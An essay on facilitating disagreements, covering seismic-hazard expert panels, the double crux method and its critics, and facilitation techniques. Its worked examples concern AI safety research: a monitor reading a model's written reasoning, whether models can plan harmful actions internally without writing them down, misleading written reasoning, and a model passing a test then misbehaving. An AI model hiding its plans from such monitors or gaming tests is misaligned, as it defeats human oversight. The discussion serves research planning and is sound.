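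Researchers who exchange estimates have the same difficulty, since an estimate of 90 per cent might rest on one argument or on twenty. So a facilitator should be wary of stopping when the numbers match, and should ask both people what their estimates rest on.

### Earthquakes

Engineers who design nuclear power plants need to know how likely severe shaking is at a site, but earthquake scientists disagree. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated the hazard in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Their mean estimates differed significantly for most eastern sites, although their medians were much closer. One extreme opinion can pull a mean far from the median. If four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean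 is about 1 in 4,800.

EPRI and two US government agencies then sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure. In its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee concluded that many of the worst pitfalls were procedural rather than technical. One was failing to accept that the experts were unlikely to reach a consensus and that no single interpretation of a complex question was correct. The committee advised analysts to look instead for the full range of technically supportable interpretations and to assess how much credibility each deserved.

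For the most complex questions, the committee recommended a panel of experts and a "technical facilitator/integrator". Each expert first evaluates the range of legitimate views, including those of rivals, and then advises the facilitator on how to represent the position of the whole technical community. Budnitz and colleagues say that the result's validity doesn't depend on whether it reflects a consensus of the panel. They also warn the facilitator not to act as a "super-expert" with the last word on whose interpretation is better.

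This facilitator must deliver more than Tyre, because engineers need a set of probabilities at the end. The committee wants the experts to endorse the final account of what they and their colleagues believe, but doesn't require them to agree about earthquakes.

The current guidance, NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, calls for the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its upper and lower limits. The original aim, as EPRI quotes it, was to represent the interpretations that the informed technical community would have if it carried out the study itself. Under the 2018 guidance, experts should leave out a view they consider indefensible rather than give it a small weight to seem inclusive. The facilitator makes sure that the experts challenge one another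 and defend their assessments, but does not evaluate the models.

The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the right range. In AI alignment, it would also be hard to decide which views are defensible. Seismologists can at least test some models against past earthquakes, whereas an alignment researcher may think a rival's whole approach belongs outside the range. Even so, a funder dividing money among several lines of research would probably find a fair account of the range more useful than a number everyone had reluctantly accepted.

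The SSHAC procedure does require consensus in one place, the independent panel's review of each study. The panel writes a letter stating whether the study followed the procedure and justified its technical judgements. The sponsor needs one verdict, so the chair must bring the panel to a consensus view. Members don't have to agree with the study's models, only on whether they are adequately justified.

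### When two people must take one decision

Partners who disagree often can't each follow their own plan. In one of Tyre's cases, two friends are working on a project together and want to take it in different directions. They have talked about it a lot, but each still finds it hard to get excited about the other's proposal. If they come to understand each other well but the project makes no progress, facilitation has not given them what they needed.

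The facilitator has good reason to aim for agreement here. The project can take only one direction at a time, and the money may run out while the two researchers are still exploring each other's assumptions. Putting off the decision also often favours whoever prefers things as they are.

Researchers who disagree may only need to agree about what to do. *Double Crux* advises people to discuss actions where possible, because it is easier to evaluate "we should do X before Y" than to converge on "X is better than Y". Suppose two people run a laboratory together and must decide whether to delay a release for a test that would certainly catch a serious flaw. If delaying does 1 unit of harm and releasing a flawed system does 20, delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5 per cent. One of them puts the chance at 10 per cent and the other at 60, so they can agree to delay without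 settling who is right. If delaying does 6 units of harm, the threshold rises to 30 per cent, and their estimates lead to different decisions. They can then keep working on the probability or agree on a rule, such as letting either of them insist on the test.

When the aim is agreement, the more junior or more tired person may give way, and everyone counts this as success. Even partners whose estimates match may know different things, as in the example of the two coins. If one partner has noticed something the other hasn't, they should discuss it before they decide, even when both already favour the same plan.

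## How does double crux work, and how often is there a double crux to find?

A belief B is a crux for someone's belief A if they would give up A on learning that B is false. Suppose Priya supports a carbon tax because she thinks it would cut emissions. That belief is a crux if she would stop supporting the tax on learning that it wouldn't cut emissions. If she would still want the tax for the revenue, the belief is one of her reasons but not a crux.

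A double crux is a crux that two people share while disagreeing about whether it is true. CFAR published the formal version in an essay by Duncan Sabien, who worked there. If Priya believes A and Leo doesn't, they look for a statement B that meets three conditions:

- Priya believes B and Leo doesn't
- if Priya learned that B was false, she would stop believing A
- if Leo learned that B was true, he would start believing A

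When two people find a double crux B for their disagreement about A, they agree that if B is true then A is true, and if B is false then A is false. One reader objected that this makes B logically equivalent to A, and asked how B could explain anything. But equivalent statements can differ a great deal in how easy they are to check. If two people agree that a shop is open exactly when its light is on, they can settle whether it is open by looking at the window. Sabien therefore recommends a B that is more concrete than A and easier to investigate. If the first B is still too vague, the two people can treat it as a new disagreement and look for a crux C beneath it.

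### Sabien's five steps

Sabien's essay *Double Crux* appeared on LessWrong on 2 January 2017. He considered the core idea fairly settled, but several people, including Tyre and Salamon, were still experimenting with how to carry it out. He admitted that CFAR's teaching was weakest on how to find cruxes. According to the later handbook entry of the same name, the method has had some preliminary success but has not been formally studied.

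He listed four prerequisites. Each person must be able to consider that they might be the one who is wrong. They must assume good faith, meaning that the other person came to their view for reasons that might have convinced anyone with the same experiences. They must believe that a well-defined question, such as how many grasshoppers are alive now, has a true answer even when nobody can find it. And they must be curious about the truth, or at least about what the other person thinks. Tyre, who is less strict, says these attitudes make double crux much easier, but that one person can do much of it alone, even if their partner has never heard of it.

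The handbook's *Double Crux* defends assuming good faith by analogy with drawing marbles from a bag in which 70 per cent are black. Predicting black every time is right 70 per cent of the time, while predicting black for 70 per cent of the draws and white for the rest is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Similarly, if most people argue honestly and one can't tell who doesn't, always assuming honesty leads to the fewest misjudgements. The argument treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it is weaker where trusting a dishonest person would do serious harm.

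The procedure itself has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60 per cent against 90.
2. Operationalise it, by defining the terms and choosing a specific case.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes alone and then compare lists, or they can search together by saying what would change their minds.
4. "Resonate", which means imagining that B is true, then that it is false, and noticing any remaining doubts about what should follow.
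5. Repeat, starting from the disagreement about B.

Tyre doesn't endorse following these steps in order. He wrote in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that finding a double crux is much more complicated in practice, and that comparing lists is not how people usually do it. More often one person makes a point and the other checks whether it is a crux for them too.

One of his real examples suggests why. Two people were arguing about open borders, and one was astonished to learn that the other expected about as many people to immigrate to the United States as under the existing policy. This was a double crux, and they resolved it with published statistics and a rough calculation. Someone who takes it for granted that open borders would bring many more immigrants is unlikely to write that assumption down as a belief that might be wrong.

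### Tyre's four moves

Tyre describes his own version as four moves in a conversation between two people and a facilitator. In the simplest case, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. He says a facilitator must also deal with inconvenient answers. He doesn't go through these one by one, but the definition of a double crux suggests a response to each.

| Move | Convenient answer | Response to an inconvenient answer |
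|---|---|---|
| Restate the first person's point and ask whether that is what they mean | Yes | Ask what is missing or wrong, and restate it again |
| Ask the first person whether they would change their mind about the dispute if the point were false | Yes | Ask what else supports their view, or whether several points together would change their mind |
| Ask the second person whether they believe the point | No | The two agree on it, so ask the second person why they still reject the conclusion |
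| Ask the second person whether they would change their mind about the dispute if the point were true | Yes | Keep it as a crux for the first person, and look for one of the second person's |

In *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, Tyre says each move can take fifteen minutes, so the facilitator has to remember which move the conversation is on. He usually starts with the person making a positive claim beyond the default. When he teaches the pattern, he has beginners practise as facilitators first, so that they only have to guide the conversation.

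Suppose Priya and Leo run a research group together. Priya wants to spend next year's budget on a monitor, a program that reads the reasoning a language model writes before it acts and raises an alarm if the text suggests a harmful plan. Leo thinks this would waste the money. The facilitator starts with Priya because she made the proposal.

Priya talks for several minutes about past experiments and how hard long tasks are. The facilitator summarizes her point as "a model can't carry out a long harmful plan without writing some of it down." Priya says that is close, but she means plans that would take a person days, since a model might manage a short one without writing anything down. The facilitator adds this to the summary, and she agrees.

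The facilitator then asks whether she would still want the monitor if models could carry out such plans without writing anything down. She wouldn't, because the monitor would have nothing to read. The facilitator asks Leo whether he believes her claim. He doesn't, because he expects the next models to do this kind of planning in their internal computations. The facilitator asks whether he would support the monitor if models did have to write these plans down. He would, so they have a double crux, and the facilitator writes it where both can see it.

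Next, the facilitator repeats these steps with the new claim. Priya's main reason for it is that models fail at long tasks when they can't write out their reasoning. She confirms the facilitator's restatement and says she would give up her claim if models did nearly as well without writing. Leo thinks they would. But if they failed, he would accept that models need to write down long plans, at least for the models the group will study next year.

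They can test this second double crux by giving a model 100 long, harmless tasks, once with written reasoning and once without. Suppose it completes 60 with written reasoning. They agree beforehand that Priya will give up her claim if the model completes at least 45 without it, and that Leo will accept her claim if the model completes 15 or fewer. A result between those thresholds, such as 30, would not settle the disagreement.

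If the result is 10, Leo should accept Priya's reason, then her claim about plans, and then the monitor. Tyre says that working back up such a chain and finding that you have changed your mind is like magic. But Leo has only predicted what he would think at each stage. He may reach the top and still dislike the project, perhaps because he would rather fund something else. Sabien's fourth step is meant to bring out such doubts before anyone runs the experiment.

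### Kinds of crux

Leo might have had two objections to the monitor, each enough on its own to make him oppose it. He might think that models can plan without writing, and also that training will make whatever they do write misleading. Convincing him that he is wrong about only one of these would leave him opposed. Tyre calls this a conjunctive crux, where a person would change their mind about the dispute only if they changed it about several things together, and he says such cruxes are common. One reader thanked him for mentioning them because their CFAR class had ignored the possibility.

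Conjunctive cruxes help explain why a crux for one person often isn't one for the other. Suppose the monitor is worth building only if models write their plans down, the writing is honest, and the monitor is cheap to run. Priya believes all three and would drop the project if any failed, so she has three cruxes. If Leo doubts only one, that one is a double crux. If he doubts all three, none is a double crux by itself, and the only crux he shares with Priya is the claim that all three hold.

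Sabien also mentions a case in which each person has something like eight considerations, of which any five would be enough. There are 56 ways to choose five of the eight, so nobody will want to test every set. He advises people to say that this is how their beliefs work and carry on in whatever way seems best.

A crux can also just restate the dispute. Mark, who had attended one of Tyre's training sessions, had been discussing with a partner whether advertising is bad on the whole. Their double crux was how bad the negative parts of advertising are. Changing his mind about that would have changed his mind about advertising, but he felt that they had moved sideways instead of deeper. He thought it would have helped to find several cruxes and continue with the most substantive. Tyre was unsure what would have helped most, but added a paragraph to his guide about first reducing a person's point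 to a simple statement. The formal definition allows Mark's crux, and even allows A to be its own crux, since anyone who stopped believing A would stop believing A. A facilitator therefore also has to ask whether B would be easier to investigate than A.

Tyre distinguishes causal cruxes from evidential ones. A causal crux is part of what led the person to the belief. An evidential crux, which he finds less common, bears on the belief but didn't produce it. For example, someone might treat beer commercials as a fair test of advertising, and say that changing their mind about beer commercials would change their mind about advertising in general.

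A commenter on Tyre's guide pointed out that a person may believe X because of Y, Y because of X, or both because of some third thing. Which of these is true affects what happens when a crux turns out to be false. Suppose Priya believed in monitors first, and so predicted that another group's monitor would catch a fault planted in a model. If it misses the fault, she should become less confident in monitors, but she still has all her original reasons for believing in them and doesn't know which is wrong. She may well say, accurately, that she is confused. A facilitator can find out early which belief came first by asking what originally led her to the view.

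### Refusing the hypothetical

The fourth move requires someone to reason from a claim they think is false. In Tyre's deliberately silly example, Barbra opposes tea because she thinks it causes cancer. Alex thinks this is crazy, but readily agrees that he would oppose tea if it did. A commenter replied that real people refuse to consider the hypothetical. When asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism, they answer that vaccines don't. If asked again, they suspect a trick. Another comment suggested that anyone who thought only unreasonable people react like this could replace tea with artificial general intelligence and cancer with existential risk.

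Tyre accepted much of this. He suspects that some people can't do it at all, and said that it gets harder for everyone as a conversation becomes heated. In public, admitting that X would change one's mind can also sound to a casual listener like endorsing X. People in his training sessions sometimes practise on statements of the form "A because B", checking whether each B is a crux for them.

Tyre also thinks that a refusal often means the person has combined two questions. In a conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests, he asked someone whether they would be more inclined to undo the recent activity if its leaders were wrong about how to bring about social change. The conversation drifted away from the question, and drifted again when he repeated it. He gently pointed this out, and together they worked out why. The protests were a strategy for reform, but they also expressed pain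 that Black Americans had endured for decades, and the person saw something wrong in telling people to keep quiet about that. So an error in the leaders' strategy was not a crux by itself. Tyre says this was an easy case, since the two trusted each other and the other person had practice at introspection. He also learnt something from it, because he had been thinking of the protests only as a strategy.

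### Constantin and Salvatier

There are few written accounts of real double crux conversations. Sarah Constantin wrote one, *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"*, about her public conversation with John Salvatier at a reunion of CFAR workshop alumni. In an earlier post, she had divided the projects of the "rationality community", the circle around CFAR and LessWrong, into those that build the community and those directed at the outside world. Salvatier thought she was neglecting the value of a community that supports intellectual work. She agreed that such work matters, but doubted that the community was doing any worth preserving.

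Salvatier was studying how creative thinking works and how to improve it, so they discussed his project. Constantin objected that he had held many conversations and run many informal experiments but had no write-up, so an outsider couldn't tell whether he had found anything. He replied that she might be overvaluing formality, and that the informal stage, when a person plays with an idea before working on it properly, influences the result most. She came to agree, partly because her own best work had come in bursts. But she still wanted to see results that others could check, even if only in a blog post.

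They ended with a disagreement about whether projects like his were making progress, and she called this their double crux. Her account clearly shows that it was a crux for her, since she says that if people in the community were developing promising ways to think better, it would be important to support them. She doesn't record Salvatier saying that he would give up his view if they weren't, and he might have answered that the community could still produce something better later. The change of mind she reports, about formality, also came while they were looking for the crux, so it didn't depend on settling it.

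### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, also found it hard to see a double crux in Constantin's account. In October 2017 he had argued that double cruxes are rare on difficult questions where reasonable people differ. His views on whether God exists and whether Britain should raise its top rate of income tax each rest on many considerations. If someone refuted the argument that a good God would not allow so much evil, he expects he would remain fairly sceptical. A believer who came to accept the argument might well keep believing for other reasons.

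Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. Lewis bet money against Carl Shulman, another researcher, on whether MIRI was doing good research. He expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but saw no reason Shulman should do the same. People can also agree on which side a consideration supports but disagree about how much weight it deserves.

Lewis thought looking for cruxes could do harm. If careful thinkers usually find that a controversial question depends on many considerations, two people who agree that it depends on one may both be giving that one too much weight. Settling that consideration would then make them more confident in a mistake. He attributed the benefits of double crux to the habits it requires, such as collaborating and being willing to change one's mind, and thought people who already had those habits would do at least as well without it.

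He had seen some exceptionally good philosophers use a different procedure. Each person first offers the considerations that most affect their own confidence. They rank these by how much they disagree about each, how much it matters to the conclusion, and how likely either of them is to change their mind about it. They discuss the top-ranked one first and move on when the next looks more productive. No single consideration has to be decisive for either person, and they can care about different ones. If neither knows enough, they stop and read about the subject.

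This procedure can lead people to avoid a double crux they have found. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do, may disagree about euthanasia with a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong even when they do more good. Their double crux may well be which ethical theory is correct. But both know that neither is likely to abandon their theory in one conversation, so they discuss something one of them might change their mind about.

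Sabien thought that about 85 per cent of Lewis's procedure was already part of double crux, while Lewis put the overlap at 25 per cent. The estimates differed because Lewis counted only the search for a shared B as double crux, and Sabien included the practices that CFAR teaches around it.

In an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien discussed with the others how conversations go wrong and what makes them go well. Sabien reported that the double crux group later did noticeably better at resolving disagreements, but noted that nobody had told the other group to turn their disagreements into specific predictions. Tyre attributes about 60 per cent of the method's power to being specific, and estimates that about half of all disagreements disappear when people operationalise them. The comparison may therefore have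 shown mainly that specific claims help, which Lewis could accept.

### Ten considerations or one

Tyre agreed with much of Lewis's criticism but not with the claim that double cruxes are rare. Suppose Alice's and Bob's views each depend on 50 factors, most of which point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. If the factors were unrelated and each had an even chance of dividing Alice and Bob, they would be on opposite sides of at least 40 of the 50 only about once in 84,000 cases. Tyre concludes that the factors are probably related, and that some underlying belief, the crux, generates the differences.

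He compared this to measuring gravity. A person may have many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. If she found out she was on the Moon, none of those reasons would matter, even though they were all sound.

The two structures give very different results when someone changes their mind about one thing. Suppose Priya starts at even odds on a question and has ten independent considerations in favour of "yes", each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Her odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. If she reverses one, so that it counts equally strongly against "yes", her odds fall to 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, and her probability is still 96 per cent. None of the ten is a crux, because she would have to reverse five of them to get back to even odds.

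Now suppose that all ten considerations depend on one belief, and that if it is false, each counts equally strongly the other way. Reversing that belief takes her odds to 1 to 58, or about 2 per cent, so it is a crux, though she might never have put it on her list. If the belief is instead that one can trust long theoretical arguments that no experiment has checked, giving it up would probably make her ten arguments worthless without turning them into evidence for the other side, and she would go back to 50 per cent.

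A hidden dependence also means she should have been less confident. If she is only 80 per cent sure of the underlying belief in the second case, her probability for the conclusion should be 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 79 per cent.

One weakness of Tyre's argument about coincidence is that people can disagree strongly while agreeing on which side each consideration supports. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that five considerations favour a conclusion and five count against it. Alice thinks each favourable one doubles the odds and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5, while Bob thinks each favourable one multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one halves them. If both start from even odds, Alice ends up at 81 per cent and Bob at 19. Something probably explains why Alice gives more weight to everything on one side, but it may be temperament, which is harder to state as a belief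 and test.

Second, Alice's 50 factors may all support the same answer because she already believes it. People who have made up their minds tend to interpret later evidence to fit. The belief that generates the others is then the one in dispute, so naming it as the crux gets them no further than Mark got with advertising.

Sabien replied to Lewis that he thought people often change their minds suddenly, for one main reason, and collect most of their other reasons afterwards. Someone may then sincerely offer twenty reasons when only one matters. He added that people who form their beliefs carefully would probably find fewer cruxes of this kind. If so, alignment researchers who have spent years weighing arguments may get less out of double crux than the average workshop participant.

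### How to tell which is common

Sabien said he would value double crux highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70 per cent of disagreements, and would lean towards giving up on it if the figure were between 10 and 25 per cent. The closest thing to a count comes from CFAR's workshops, where pairs typically had about 20 minutes to find something they disagreed about and look for a double crux. Of 124 participants who filled in a form afterwards, 49 per cent said they had found one. This group rated the conversation 8.1 out of 10 on average, and the rest rated it 7.6.

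The 49 per cent falls within Sabien's higher range, but it is weak evidence about long-standing disputes between researchers. The participants chose their own topics, often ones they had only just discovered they disagreed about. They had also just learnt what a double crux was, and nobody checked whether settling the crux would have changed both people's minds, so a crux like Mark's would have counted as a success.

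Lewis proposed checking the cruxes people name against the probabilities they give, a test that doesn't depend on people recognising a crux correctly. If A can't be true unless B is, A can't be more probable than B. So someone who is 90 per cent sure a tax rise would be bad, but only 60 per cent sure it would cause a recession, can't consistently say it would be bad only if it caused one. Lewis offered to bet that even people trained to find cruxes would break this rule with more than a quarter of the cruxes they named.

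The rule is a little too strict for how people use the word "crux". Someone who says "I would change my mind" may mean only that their confidence would fall to 50 per cent. A person who is 60 per cent sure of B could then be up to 80 per cent sure of A (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). The tax example fails even this looser test, so the test could still identify people who call a strong consideration a crux.

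In a more direct study, researchers would ask both people, before they talk, for their probability on the main question and on each consideration they think important. They would also ask what the main probability would become if a given consideration turned out to be false. If every answer looked like Priya's 96 per cent, Lewis would be right about that dispute. If one answer fell to 2 per cent for one person and rose as far for the other, they would have a double crux. The researchers would then have to settle some of these considerations and see whether people's probabilities changed as they had predicted, since, according to the handbook entry, someone may check B and find that their belief in A hasn't shifted. Researchers have since measured cruxes among forecasters who disagreed about AI risk.

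Until there are more studies of this kind, the type of disagreement is probably the best guide to whether there is a double crux to find. Tyre says double crux is ideal for two people who have strong intuitions and must make a real decision together. A plan often fails if any one of its conditions fails, so disputes about plans should have more cruxes than disputes about what is true. Lewis wrote mainly about questions such as whether God exists, where many separate pieces of evidence add up. Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe looks more like the questions Lewis wrote about, while choosing whether to fund a particular monitor looks more like the decisions Tyre describes.

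Tyre also has a method for disagreements with many considerations, fairly close to what Lewis recommends. The two people write down all the important considerations, check that the list is complete, and take them one at a time, splitting the larger ones where necessary. He says this requires paper and a firm but gentle facilitator, because nearly everyone tries to jump between points. People can concentrate on one concern only when they can see that someone has written down the others and will come back to them.

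## Which skills does the facilitator use during the conversation?

Tyre estimates that about 40 per cent of his repertoire lies outside double crux, including ways of managing people's intentions and goals and of helping someone put a half-formed idea into words. He doesn't say in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* how he arrived at that figure, and techniques are hard to count, so it is only his impression of his own habits. In a session he would often need these techniques and double crux at once. For example, while a facilitator asks Leo whether a claim is a crux for him, she also has to notice that Priya stopped talking five minutes ago.

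### What each person has at stake

A facilitator watches for reactions that are too strong for what somebody has just said. A researcher who has been relaxed for an hour may answer a small factual question curtly, change the subject, or argue against a claim nobody has made. Tyre thinks this behaviour is often defensive and is weak evidence about her lasting character, including whether she cares about the truth.

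One cause he looks for is a bucket error, CFAR's name for treating several questions as one, so that answering one seems to answer them all. *Bucket Errors*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, gives the example of a schoolgirl named Sally, who treats whether she spelled a word correctly and whether she can be a writer as the same question. When her teacher praises her work but mentions that she misspelled "ocean", Sally insists that "oshun" is correct, bursts into tears and runs into a closet, shouting that she can too be a writer.

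The chapter describes the error as a faulty implication. Sally believes, without having noticed it, that a spelling mistake means she can't be a writer. When evidence of a mistake turns up, she can't bear that conclusion, so she denies the mistake. She would do better to give up the implication, but as long as she believes it, denying the mistake does less harm than accepting it and giving up writing. A facilitator who just keeps repeating the evidence is therefore likely to get a firmer denial, or a concession that harms the person.

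Suppose Mara has spent four years on one approach to alignment, and a colleague tells her that an important experiment failed to replicate. She disputes the statistics for half an hour. The facilitator asks, "If it didn't replicate, what would you have to do?" Mara says she would have to close her group. The facilitator asks whether she really would, and after a while Mara says no, because the experiment was one of six reasons for the approach. She can now look at the statistics without feeling that her group depends on them.

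The handbook gives much the same advice to people who notice they are avoiding a piece of information. They should ask what would be bad about accepting it, and remember that they can accept a fact and still decide freely what to do about it. Salamon, who wrote about bucket errors before the handbook did, lists the decisions that the information does not force her to make, then promises herself time to get them right.

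Sometimes the questions are connected. One reader pointed out to Salamon that a fatal flaw in a start-up is a good reason not to commit fully to it, and he couldn't see how to separate the two. *Bucket Errors* partly allows for this, since even Sally's spelling has some bearing on her ambitions. If all six of Mara's reasons came from the failed experiment, closing the group might be the right decision, and reassuring her would do her a disservice. The facilitator asks only to find out how strong the connection is, and Mara has to answer.

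People can also separate questions too much. A theorist who has a different excuse for each of eight failed predictions may never consider what the failures imply as a group. In that case, the facilitator would do better to ask about all eight together.

People can feel threatened when asked for their cruxes. In another of the handbook's examples, Parker, an atheist, joins a worship group, becomes happier, and grows slightly more inclined to convert. Parker's sibling is horrified and keeps demanding the reasons, and Parker starts avoiding the subject. The chapter suggests that Parker has mixed up whether Christianity is true with whether Parker can belong to the group. An alignment researcher whose friends all share one view of the problem could be in a similar position. Tyre advises being openly curious, since people who expect him to exploit any misstep won't relax enough to consider that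 they might be wrong. When he has views of his own, he finds it also helps to offer his cruxes sincerely.

The facilitator risks seeing bucket errors where people simply have a good objection. According to the handbook, the idea has no formal research behind it, though it seemed right to most of CFAR's alumni. The idea draws on a well-studied effect in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. For instance, someone who wonders whether a plan is likely to succeed may instead answer whether they can imagine it succeeding.

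Tyre often runs out of ways to help when one or both people have what he calls a psychological blind spot. He considered the lack of a method for this one of the most important gaps in his repertoire. tsvibt suggests that a facilitator should point out when a debater is evading a question. That may work if the debater can then recognise the evasion, but someone with a blind spot may sincerely deny it. A less risky suggestion from tsvibt is that when somebody is struggling with a thought, the facilitator can ask the other person to give them a few moments of quiet.

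### Talking past each other

Two people may be talking past each other if each seems to be answering a slightly different question, or if they use the same word but give very different examples of it. Tyre says this happens all the time, often without either person noticing, as one would expect from the double illusion of transparency. He asks the two people to paraphrase each other or to operationalise the claim.

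A paraphrase that repeats an ambiguous word may not reveal that two researchers use it differently. Suppose Priya says that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has failed, and Leo says it is going well. If Leo restates her view as "you think interpretability has failed", she will agree, but he still won't know what she means by "failed". The facilitator asks her, "What would you expect to see by now if it were working?" She says she would expect a tool that lets a company certify that a model isn't deceiving anyone. Leo agrees that no such tool exists, but he never expected one so soon. He was thinking of tools that find faults researchers have planted in small models. Priya agrees that those exist.

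Tyre estimates that about half of disagreements disappear in this way, but this is his impression, not a count of cases. He adds that it happens less often than people think. The proportion is probably lower among disagreements that reach a facilitator, because the researchers have usually already tried to clear up the easy misunderstandings.

If two people agree about all the facts and about every specific version of the question, but still seem to have different attitudes, Tyre thinks they should take this as a warning sign that a disagreement may remain. For example, Priya might still grimace when Leo suggests hiring an interpretability researcher. Perhaps she thinks the field draws talented people away from more urgent work, a concern that neither of their specific claims covered. The facilitator can catch this by asking, "If we settled the question as we've now written it, would that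 settle what you were arguing about?"

He also likes to ask people to describe a specific best case, a technique he took from a series of posts about being specific. A facilitator might ask a theorist, "Suppose your research goes as well as you could hope. What does a company do differently because of it?" The answer gives the other person something definite to question. If the theorist has no answer, they may have no plan, or the research may be too early for anyone to reasonably expect one.

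The hard part is deciding when to interrupt. Stopping for a paraphrase takes time, breaks the speaker's train of thought, and can feel like a school exercise to someone who is sure they have understood. A facilitator who stops for every ambiguity will exhaust both people, so she has to judge which misunderstandings affect the question they came to discuss. Salamon values Tyre's help with this judgement. She also reports that he has sometimes paraphrased one person in a way that the other could understand but could not have come up with.

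### From many paragraphs to one statement

People rarely state their point in a single sentence. Tyre writes in *The Basic Double Crux pattern* that they produce many paragraphs that circle around it. The facilitator has to find a simple statement that captures the point without leaving out anything important, and Tyre wants the speaker to accept it enthusiastically. He calls this distillation.

For example, a researcher explains for ten minutes why she distrusts safety tests. She talks about a model that passed a test and then misbehaved, a company that chose which tests to publish, and students who prepare for an exam by memorising old papers. The facilitator suggests, "You think companies cheat." She says, "Sort of." The facilitator takes this as a no and asks what is wrong with the summary. She explains that test results can mislead without any cheating. The facilitator tries again: "Once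 people start choosing models because they pass a test, passing it is weaker evidence than it used to be, even if everybody is honest." "That's exactly it," she says. This covers all three of her examples, and the facilitator can now ask whether it is a crux.

Tyre says the statement may combine several conditions, and a facilitator who drops one to make it neater can change how plausible it is. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of three independent conditions should be about 51 per cent sure that all three hold (0.8³). Leaving one out raises the figure to 64 per cent (0.8²).

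A very short story sometimes works better than an abstract claim. "Competition makes companies careless" could mean many things, but a story can show the order of events and the motive: "A company sees a warning sign in March, its rival releases a model in April, and by May the company has explained the sign away."

An enthusiastic yes is better evidence than a polite one that the facilitator has understood the speaker, but the speaker may be enthusiastic because the facilitator's restatement is better than their original idea. In that case, they adopt the restatement and defend it for the rest of the session, and their own reason is lost. The facilitator can check for this by asking whether the restatement explains an example the speaker gave earlier, or by asking for a new example. If the researcher who distrusts tests now describes a company faking its results, the facilitator has probably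 misunderstood her.

### Keeping track of the threads

In most conversations, people open new threads faster than they finish old ones. Tyre writes down the chain of double cruxes and keeps it in view, and a facilitator can do the same with every thread that somebody wants to return to. Salamon has explained that this helps her because she can stop to paraphrase her partner, knowing that they can still return to the point she was keeping in mind.

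In the dispute over Priya's monitor, the facilitator could write "Should we spend next year's budget on the monitor?" at the top of the sheet and list the threads below it.

| Thread | Could it change the answer? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Can models carry out long plans without writing them down? | Yes, for both | Discuss it now |
| Will training make what models write misleading? | Yes, for Leo | Return to it after the first thread |
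| How much will the monitor cost? | Yes, if it costs more than the budget | Priya looks up the figure in the break |
| Do AI companies care about safety? | Neither can say how | Leave it for another day |

Tyre considers it a core skill to know which goals the participants have met and what they need to do next. When they get lost, the facilitator summarises: "We're asking whether models can plan without writing, because that decides whether the monitor would have anything to read. Leo was about to say why he thinks they can. Priya's point about cost is on the sheet."

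Choosing the wrong thread wastes a lot of time. If each of the four double crux moves takes fifteen minutes, finding one double crux takes an hour, so a four-hour session allows four at most. One or two is more realistic, since Tyre says that most of the time is spent on other things.

But nobody can be sure in advance which thread will matter, and a facilitator who pulls people back too quickly may cut off the one that does. She can ask, "How does this bear on the budget?" rather than call Leo's remark irrelevant. If he can explain, the others learn something about his reasoning. If he can't but still feels that it matters, the remark belongs on the sheet, because it may be the beginning of an objection he can't yet state.

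When the facilitator writes Leo's thread on the sheet, she should check the wording with him. If it is in Priya's words, he may feel that he has lost part of the argument before it starts. The facilitator also shouldn't promise to return to every thread when there clearly won't be time. tsvibt's proposal allows for several conversations on the same topic, with time between them for the debaters to collect data or think over each other's views. The facilitator would start each new round by summarising the previous ones, and could use the last session's sheet to do so.

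### Objections that a person cannot yet put into words

When a researcher says "I follow every step, but I still don't believe it," the facilitator treats the remark as a sign that the researcher may know something relevant, and tries to help them work out what it is. In a debate, the researcher would usually lose the point for saying this.

The facilitator can use Tyre's method of varying examples. Suppose Priya proposes that one AI model should check another's work. Leo can't fault her argument, but the proposal makes him uneasy. The facilitator varies the checker and asks for Leo's reaction each time.

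| Who checks the model's work? | Is Leo uneasy? |
|---|---|
| A person | No |
| A copy of the same model | Yes |
| A weaker model from the same company, with the same training data | Yes |
| Another company's model, with different training data | No |
| Another company's model that learnt from the first model's answers | Yes |

The fourth case shows that Leo doesn't object to all AI checkers, and the fifth shows that using a different company's checker isn't enough for him. He seems worried about a shared source. The facilitator suggests, "Two systems that learnt from the same source will miss the same mistakes?" If Leo accepts this, Priya has an objection she can answer or test. The facilitator should first try a new case and predict his reaction, because a pattern that fits his first five answers may not fit the sixth.

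Choosing the cases takes some knowledge of the subject. Five features that can each be present or absent give 32 possible cases, and a facilitator who doesn't know that models can learn from each other's answers wouldn't think of the last row. People's reactions may also become less reliable as the cases get stranger. Once Leo has guessed the pattern, he may start giving answers that fit it.

A person can also start from the vague feeling itself. Gendlin's *Experiential Focusing and Psychotherapy* (2016) describes Focusing as attending inwardly until a "felt sense" of a problem forms. At first there may be only a blank or a vague tension. Hendricks's *Focusing-Oriented Experiential Psychotherapy* traces the idea to 1950s work at the University of Chicago by Gendlin, a philosopher, and Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy. After listening to hundreds of recorded therapy sessions,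 they noticed that successful clients attended to something vague but definite. They paused, searched for words, and often came up with a metaphor.

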